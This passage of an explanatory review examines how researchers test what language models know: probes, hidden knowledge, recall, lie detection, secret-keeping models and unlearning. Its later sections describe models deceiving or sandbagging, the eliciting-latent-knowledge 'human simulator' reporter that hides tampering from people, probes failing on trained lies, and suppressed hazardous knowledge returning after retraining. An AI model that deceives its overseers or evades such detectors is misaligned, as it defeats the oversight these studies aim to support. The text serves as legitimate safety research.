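A failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. Zahedi and colleagues also tried to swap words in antonym and translation tasks, and succeeded for at most 7% of pairs. But when they copied the whole hidden state from a text containing the new word, the answer changed in 80% to 88% of cases. The model was using the word, but the lens gave the wrong direction for it. Allowing more complicated edits doesn't fully solve the problem, because almost any network can pass a causal test if the maps are unrestricted.

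A probe's direction can also mix information the network uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of simpler features and studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Removing features important to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features important only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

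A network can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in vision models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer states changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those states. If use determines what a network knows, a researcher who relied on probes alone would have missed this knowledge.

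These problems complicate a medical study, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 patient cases and flagged 65 (45%) of the 144 that doctors considered hazardous. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues then shifted the hidden states for missed hazards towards those for detected ones. The strongest shift corrected 19 of the 79 misses but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. They concluded that the model knows the hazards nearly perfectly, but that most of this knowledge fails to reach its output.

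But the dataset contains a possible shortcut. One doctor wrote half of the cases, and 132 of those 200 were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A probe that only recognized which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The push also followed a different direction from the one that separated hazardous from harmless cases. This kind of editing corrected few errors, but the study doesn't establish how much the model knew about the hazards or whether it used that knowledge.

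### A fact that never affects any output

Suppose the company's network holds each employee's random code in its hidden state at layer 10, but every later layer multiplies those numbers by zero. A linear probe at layer 10 can read the codes, but no prompt can make them affect the network's output.

If extraction is enough for knowledge, the network knows the codes. Under Flint's proposal it doesn't, because swapping one code for another wouldn't change what the network does, though someone who counts the sunken map as knowledge may want to count the codes too. The codes are unlike the entries in Otto's notebook because nothing in the network uses them. They also fail Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, however accurate they are, and they aren't tacit knowledge in Davies's sense because they cause no behavior.

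Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a network, because information that never affects the output can't reduce the loss. Unused information in real networks is more likely left over from an earlier step, as "Texas" may have been at the last token, or a by-product of something the network does use. Showing that a real network never uses a fact is also much harder than finding one use. If Zahedi and colleagues had edited only the last token, they might have concluded that the model answered without using "Texas".

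A developer could make the hidden codes available by retraining the later layers to read them, which is why Hewitt would want to know they are there. But that possibility doesn't settle whether the network knew the codes before retraining. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a dispositional belief, which a person already has, from a mere disposition to form a belief. For example, you may never have considered whether this paragraph has more than 20 words, but you would believe that it does as soon as you checked. Before retraining, the company's network is at most disposed to acquire the knowledge, even though it already holds every code.

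## Do language models hold facts they fail to state?

The company's network, which held codes that no output used, was an invented, extreme example. Real language models often fail to state a fact when asked for it directly, even though the fact affects some of their other outputs. Leaving aside models trained to conceal or forget things, researchers have studied this in two ways. Some compare a model's outputs with what a probe reads from its hidden states. Others look only at outputs and test whether a different prompt or more computing time gets the model to state the fact.

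### Knowledge relative to a scoring method

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the program running the model usually picks tokens partly at random. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well the model can be used to rank possible answers. A scoring method S takes a question q and a candidate answer, and uses the model to give the answer a number. Each right answer is then paired with each plausible wrong one, and the model's knowledge of the fact relative to S is

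K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose the right answers are "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT", and the wrong ones are "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth". That makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If "Canberra, ACT" scores below "Sydney" and the other five pairs are in the right order, K is 5/6. Knowledge is perfect when K is 1. The full definition averages K over every wording of the question, though the experiment used only one wording per question.

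An external scoring method can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method can also use hidden states. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a clearly higher average K than every external method.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. They chose questions whose answers are hard to guess: who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them right or wrong. In 64% of cases the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it.

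Of the three external methods, the first measured the probability that the model would generate the answer, and the second adjusted that probability for the answer's length. The third measured the probability that the model would call the answer correct when shown it.

The internal method was a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the question and answer. It was trained on 2,000 other questions the model had answered correctly. For each question, the model's correct answer was the positive example, and a wrong answer, sampled with more randomness, was the negative example. Including questions the model got wrong might have taught the probe to detect whether the model knew the subject instead of which answer was right.

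The table shows Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
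| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe had the highest average K for all three models on all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. That share fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which required that no right answer appear in any wording and that the reference answer have a probability below 1%.

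These failures limit how much the probe can improve a model's answers. Taking the most likely token at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the samples, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time.

### What the 40% gap includes

The probe learned from labeled examples, while the external methods had no training. The researchers removed overlapping questions, so the probe can't have learned the tested facts, but it may have learned general signs of a right answer. Its positive examples all matched a reference answer exactly, and its negative examples were sampled with more randomness than usual. The probe might therefore favor names written in a standard form, and the reference answers added to the test are written that way too.

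Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a shortcut of this kind in another task, writing conclusions to logical arguments. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. But those models often failed by writing fragments, and visible features should help less when every candidate is the name of a company or a person.

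A second problem is that Gekhman and colleagues' definition refers to every external method, and they tested three. Taken literally, the condition may be impossible to meet. For any two tokens w and v,

log P(w) − log P(v) = (u_w − u_v) · h

where h is the last hidden state and the vectors u are fixed parts of the model. A vocabulary has far more tokens than h has entries, so someone who knows those vectors and sees all the probabilities can usually solve for h. An external method could then include a probe on the last hidden state. The 40% is better understood as the difference between two decoder families, linear probes on the best layer and three simple scores.

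Recognizing an answer is also easier than producing it. The probe reads a hidden state that the model computed after receiving both the question and the answer. Once "Volvo Buses" is in the input, the model can draw on whatever it has stored about Volvo Buses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" was anywhere in the hidden states when the model was about to write "BMW". That difference can't explain the whole gap, though, because the third external method also gave the model the answer, and the probe outperformed that method in every comparison.

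Villuri and colleagues also asked at what point a correct judgment fails to reach a model's output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the log-probabilities of "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887. This difference was generally higher for valid conclusions, but it favored "YES" even for invalid ones. Moving the cutoff to a value fitted on other problems raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

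For versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's lead over the output probabilities shrank to 0.010 and 0.008. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This seems right for their task, but it doesn't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result. The external methods in that study already used probabilities, and adding the same amount to every answer's score can't change the ranking. The two studies can be compared by the probe's remaining lead, which was small for yes-or-no logic but substantial for names. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which controls for wording, also reports a gap between hidden states and yes-or-no answers on causal questions that go against common sense.

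Another concern is that a probe may detect only how hard a question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. In most cases, a probe trained on another model's hidden states did about as well as one trained on the model's own. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time on factual ones. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the probe on the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Gekhman and colleagues largely avoid this problem, because K compares answers to the same question.

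A probe may also have trouble with wrong answers that come from strong associations, as the answer "BMW" for the B58 may have. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models produce such errors through nearly the same internal steps as correct answers. It concludes that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored information, not whether the answer is true.

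### Encoded facts and known facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoided probes altogether, which let them test models whose weights are secret. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Their two central terms are:

- A model encodes a fact if at least one of two prompts brings it out. Both include the original article up to the fact. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other asks a question about it.
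- A model knows a fact if it correctly answers all four of a set of questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, in different wordings.

A model attempted each question eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The researchers tested encoding only without thinking, which is the text a model generates for itself before it answers, and tested knowledge both with and without it.

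The strongest of the 13 models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without thinking first. Making a model larger mostly helped it encode more facts. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, but the share encoded but not recalled grew.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the articles and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited fifth and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Many errors about obscure subjects are therefore failures to recall facts the model has stored.

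Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge follows from the definitions, because encoding requires only one success in two prompts, while knowledge requires four successes. If all prompts were equally hard and a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Real results are not independent. Changing the wording made no significant difference, but in the larger models 40–50% of failures were on the reverse questions alone, which here ask for the band.

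The encoding test also gives the model a lot of help. Half of the article extracts were longer than about 100 words, and the extracts may contain clues that let a model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess, but a fact still counts as "encoded" if the model can produce it with help from the source text, which a user who needs the fact usually doesn't have.

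### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed that whether a model can state a fact can depend on the word order of its training sentences. Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, as in this example, but almost never if they had put the name first. In the second case, the right name was no more likely than a random name from the training data, so a different probability cutoff would not have revealed it.

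A similar difference appeared for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It could name him when the prompt stated that she was Tom Cruise's mother. The model could therefore reverse the relation, but failed to do so when it had to rely on what it had stored in training.

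Left-to-right training explains much of the reversal curse. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, a sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to predict B after A, but doesn't directly train it to predict A after B. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts are rare. They reduced it by also training on reversed text that kept names and other chosen phrases in their normal word order.

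Calderon and colleagues argue that the curse is a failure of recall. In their multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so they conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions. But a multiple-choice question lists the answer among its options. If one option is Love and Money, the model can go from the band to its bassist, the direction it learned, and check whether the name matches the one in the question. Someone with an ordinary phone book can likewise find which of four people owns a number by looking up each name. A model could therefore answer these questions correctly even if it had learned the association in only one direction.

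Training that fixes the reversal curse may store the fact a second time. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences. This raised accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45% for a Gemma model and 86% for BERT. Accuracy was zero when training never hid the first-named item, so the models needed practice in predicting it.

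Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the hidden states for each fact and its reverse and found them far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier could not tell a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. This suggests that the model stores a fact and its reverse separately, although a nonlinear link remains possible. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a fix that keeps left-to-right training and changes only the training data.

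### Memorized biographies

A model can memorize a text without being able to answer questions about it, even in the direction it was trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and asked them about the other half.

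When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the questions. Larger models and longer training didn't help. Accuracy improved greatly when the training data included several versions of each biography, in different words or with the sentences shuffled. Including several versions for some people also improved accuracy on questions about people who had only one.

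Probing the models suggested a reason for this. After varied training, a nearly linear probe could read a person's attributes from the hidden states at their name. Without that variety, the information was spread over the rest of the biography. Such a model might produce the birth city only after text that already included the birth date. The city is in the weights, but a user would have to supply text they probably don't have to extract it.

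Adding question-and-answer examples to the original training, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with a single biography per person. So whether a model can use a stored fact can depend on what else it was learning when it stored the fact. If a model fails to answer a question, even after fine-tuning on similar questions, that doesn't show that the fact is missing.

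### Does thinking retrieve a fact or infer it?

Thinking gives a language model extra decoding time, because generating more text before the answer lets it do more computation. In terms of algorithmic knowledge, the model's algorithm runs for longer, just as the agent factoring 8,633 continued its divisions in later rounds.

In Calderon and colleagues' study, models trained to think could recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know without thinking. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. The strongest models still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

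The benefit of thinking is surprising because most of these questions need no chain of reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations on Gemini-2.5-Flash. They first replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra computation apparently helped even though the words had no relevant content. The benefit had a limit, and on one of the sets it declined once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens.

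The content of the thinking mattered too. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the improvement, measured by whether at least one of many attempts was right. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could when given the first nine.

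Incorrectly recalled facts can also mislead a model. On one set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the model's thinking were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions account for some of that difference, but a smaller difference remained when comparing attempts at the same question.

These results could mean that thinking helps a model find a stored answer or work the answer out from other things it knows. Thinking might also produce more varied guesses, which would raise the chance that one of 100 attempts is right, especially if the answer is a year. Calderon and colleagues argue against this last explanation because models trained to think became more consistently right across attempts, as well as more likely to be right at least once. Most of the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason, became less consistent,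 so more varied guesses may explain their gains.

The main evidence that thinking helps by retrieval rather than inference is that it recovered less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. If the model was inferring answers, it should sometimes have succeeded without having stored them. But a model that hasn't stored a fact has probably also stored less about the same subject, so it has less to infer from. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this, and prefer retrieval because it is the simpler explanation for questions that need only one fact. Even a simple question can allow some inference, though, since a model that lists nine kings can rule them out when asked for the tenth.

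Training can also make models better at retrieving the facts they have stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't generate their best reasoning for recall questions by default, and that rewarding them for correct answers can improve it. The text that best helps a model recall a fact need not be a logical argument, or even make sense to a person.

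Testing a model on facts that can't be inferred from anything else would distinguish retrieval from inference. Suppose the company trains a thinking model on its list of random 20-bit codes, and the model can recite the list but can't give employee 417's code without thinking first. If it gets the code right after thinking, it must have retrieved it, since a guess would almost certainly fail and no other fact about the employee would help. The model might recite the list from the beginning until it reaches 417, in which case the code was stored all along, but the model needed the 416 codes before it to retrieve it.

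## Does a model still know what it denies or was trained to forget?

Nobody trained the network in the last example to withhold employee 417's code, but developers sometimes train a model to deny having a piece of information, or try to erase hazardous knowledge before releasing the weights. In both cases the model's answers no longer show what it has stored, so whether it still knows the information depends on which other decoders count.

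### The vault and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond. A network predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera went on showing it. To predict that misleading video, the network presumably has to represent the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train the network to report such facts.

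An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a decoder that reads the network's hidden states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases they understand well enough to label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator finds the network's own record of where the diamond is and puts it into human terms.
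- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The two reporters give the same answers in every case that people labeled correctly, so they have the same training loss. They disagree only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

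V-information can't distinguish the two reporters either, since it scores decoders by their average loss on cases with known answers. A smaller family V would help only if it excluded the human simulator and kept the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties meant to favor honest reporters and found plausible cases in which each would fail. This worst-case argument shows that a low loss doesn't rule out the human simulator, but not that training would usually produce it.

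### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". A linear probe reads the hidden state for each text and outputs a probability p that the text is true. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

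[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one. Without the second term, a probe could output 0.5 every time and have zero loss. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" state from the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from the "No" states, so that the probe can't just detect whether the last word is "Yes" or "No".

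Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own output probabilities and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so the researchers scored CCS using whichever labeling was more accurate. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which reduced the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%.

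CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe tracking any yes-or-no property of a question can achieve the same loss as one tracking the truth. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has a loss of zero, though h has nothing to do with the answer.

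The theorem doesn't prove that a linear probe can compute h or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether movie reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then did no better than guessing on the reviews, and many of its probes separated the two words perfectly. When the prompt instead included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted that opinion. In another version, Alice answered wrongly only when a text was about a company. Almost half the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics.

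A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the hidden states still held the right answers, but training on the consistency loss produced a different decoder. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs themselves, since in the simpler version a probe could have got the same result by checking whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. They still expect the problem to persist in methods that come after CCS. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and those beliefs are consistent too. Adding consistency requirements would therefore not rule them out, just as more labels on easy cases would not rule out the human simulator.

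Later methods perform better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without labels can match or exceed human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. But researchers can establish this only on tasks where someone can judge the answers, and on those tasks the two reporters agree.

### Detecting lies on unfamiliar data

Probes trained on labeled examples of one kind of lie can detect that kind very well. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell whether a model was arguing for an answer deceptively. The probes did no better than guessing on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers then repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and trained another. They found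 20 directions that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Because many different probes fit the same examples, the examples can't determine which probes will work on a new kind of lie.

Sometimes the probe detects something else. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that read only a model's text to catch sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. The detectors had learned to recognize which model was writing, so they caught 89% of cases when the evaluation mixed text from different models but only 2% when all the text came from one model.

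Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned the models themselves to answer whether they had just lied, which is a more flexible decoder than a probe. They collected lies by asking a model a question neutrally, asking again under pressure, and looking for answers that contradicted the first one. This gave about 200,000 examples from 12 settings. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 models from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other types, barely better than asking without fine-tuning. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

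Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a lie. When Hopkins and colleagues had a stronger model check their labels, about a quarter changed. A model playing a company spokesperson may have different beliefs in that role. A model that followed a planted hint but gave another reason for its answer may have no access to the real cause, in which case the label refers to a fact the model can't report.

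Ordinary chat training may make sycophantic lies even harder for probes to detect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, whose probes missed such lies, found that this training moves their representation further from those of other kinds of truth and falsehood.

### Models with a secret

Researchers train models to keep a secret so that they can study concealment knowing what is hidden. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of these models. One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction. The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender.

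The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required the information. The gender model, for example, answered questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The trained models did much better than the originals, and about as well as an original model given the secret in its prompt. The secret therefore guided the models' behavior, as the condition of use for belief requires. The gender model's hidden states showed strong signs of the user's gender in some examples while it was denying any knowledge of it.

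A second language model then guessed each secret using various techniques. Those that relied only on the first model's inputs and outputs worked best. Reading the hidden states also helped, but less. So access to a model's internals doesn't automatically give an analyst the best decoder.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven earlier families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may now believe it, or may say it as a reflex. The researchers therefore trained 13 models that mention the hidden fact in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. They also tested the models on new tasks that required the fact without asking about it. The models with a gender secret behaved as intended on 60–78% of these tasks.

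They then compared these models with models that had only been prompted to lie. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On prompted lies, the detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On trained lies, an earlier probe fell to 0.52, a method based on output probabilities to 0.50, and the researchers' own probe to 0.65. Their probe still worked when a prompt produced the same gender secret, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have caused the failure.

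A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the secret. Cooney and colleagues point out that this circularity is hard to escape, because testing a lie detector requires showing that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The available tests therefore favor lies that some method can already catch. Within those limits, the probes failed on models that were using the secret in other tasks, so a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is honest.

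### Removing a fact or suppressing it

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it can no longer use certain information. Most tests of these methods consist of questions about that information, but *K-Bench* (2026) notes that some methods may block the answers while leaving the underlying representation intact.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with Shannon's measure. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if and only if

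I(U(θ);Y) = 0

The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from random variation in training. Mutual information works here because Deeb and Roger treat the answer as something that could have been different. It was no use for deciding whether a network knew the capital of Australia, because that answer was fixed.

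The standard is strict because it requires that no possible decoder could recover the information. The company's encrypted codes would still count as present in the weights even after everyone had lost the key. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not always require meeting this standard.

Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real model, so researchers test for it by retraining. They take a set of facts that a model has supposedly forgotten, retrain it on some of them, and ask it for the rest. The facts must be independent, so that learning some doesn't help the model guess the others. Suppose the company's network seems to have forgotten all 1,000 codes. The company retrains it on 800 of them and asks for the other 200. If the network gives many of the 200 correctly, they must have been in its weights before the retraining, because the 800 codes contain no information about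 the other 200.

This can work because unlearning tends to suppress all the facts together, and retraining on some of them can restore the rest. If a model is retrained on the same facts it is then tested on, it is harder to tell whether it had kept them or relearned them. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that researchers had edited out of a model returned after a single training step, but that step used the secret itself. A probe could still read the secret perfectly after the edit and before that step, which is better evidence that the edit had not removed it.

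Deeb and Roger applied their test mainly to Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 questions and testing on 157. They tried three unlearning methods and measured

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact, so most of the information was still in the model.

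They also used random birthdays, which no model could infer. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining on some of them, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. When a model had first learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so little or nothing was recovered. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts from the original training, so results on models with implanted secrets may not carry over to what models learn in their original training.

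A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger partly tested this by training a model to hide certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

### Newer methods and models that never saw the material

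Later studies have mostly found the same weakness. According to *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models treated with two common methods regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous topics after modest retraining. Other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behavior. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten details can return even after training on harmless text, and that the form of the sentences mattered more than their topic. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) made some progress. It used Deeb and Roger's test to compare models that had forgotten equally much before retraining, and less of the knowledge returned with its new method.

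The most useful comparison is with a model that never had the information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid a safeguard added to a model trained on the full data. The unrelated text can't have taught that model the biology, so the safeguard had only suppressed knowledge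 the model already had.

The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they could understand the material but had not stored it. A model could answer many of the original multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the material, because always choosing the longest option was right for 46% of them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a version that left out questions other models could answer from the options alone.

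### How many examples may a decoder use?

Retraining a network and then asking it a question is a decoder that takes the network's weights as input and outputs an answer. It can find information that no probe on the original hidden states would reveal. But with enough examples, retraining could also teach the network almost any fact it had never contained.

For independent facts, the number of retraining examples doesn't matter as long as they contain no information about the fact being tested. The company could retrain its network on 999 codes, and a correct answer for the remaining one would still have to come from the weights. But many abilities can't be divided this way. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, where almost any exercise helps with the others.

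Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting bits instead of examples. As in prequential coding, they record the loss on each answer just before the model trains on it. With n examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (sum of these losses) − n × (final loss on new examples)

EDL measures the amount of information the model absorbed from the answers that also helps it predict new cases. If the labels are random, training doesn't improve those predictions, so the expected EDL is zero.

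A large gain from a few bits is the sign that fine-tuning has revealed something instead of teaching it. Suppose the company's network had only suppressed its codes. The first 10 codes in retraining might take 20 bits each to encode, and the rest almost none because the suppression is gone. The EDL is then about 200 bits, yet the network can now give 200 codes that it was not retrained on, which contain 4,000 bits. If the network had never stored the codes, every new code would still take 20 bits after retraining, so the EDL would be zero and accuracy on the other 200 wouldn't rise.

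A single example can be enough to show a model which task it faces. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4" or "a simple addition problem", depending on the task. If a model is equally unsure which of 16 tasks it faces, and each would give a different answer to the first question, that answer takes 4 bits to encode and determines all the later ones. Experiments have found similar effects in real models. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from one example are often enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap under study. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits.

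But a low count doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because a short rule takes few bits to teach. The count also depends on the training method, and it covers only the answers, so it leaves out whatever the model learns from the questions.

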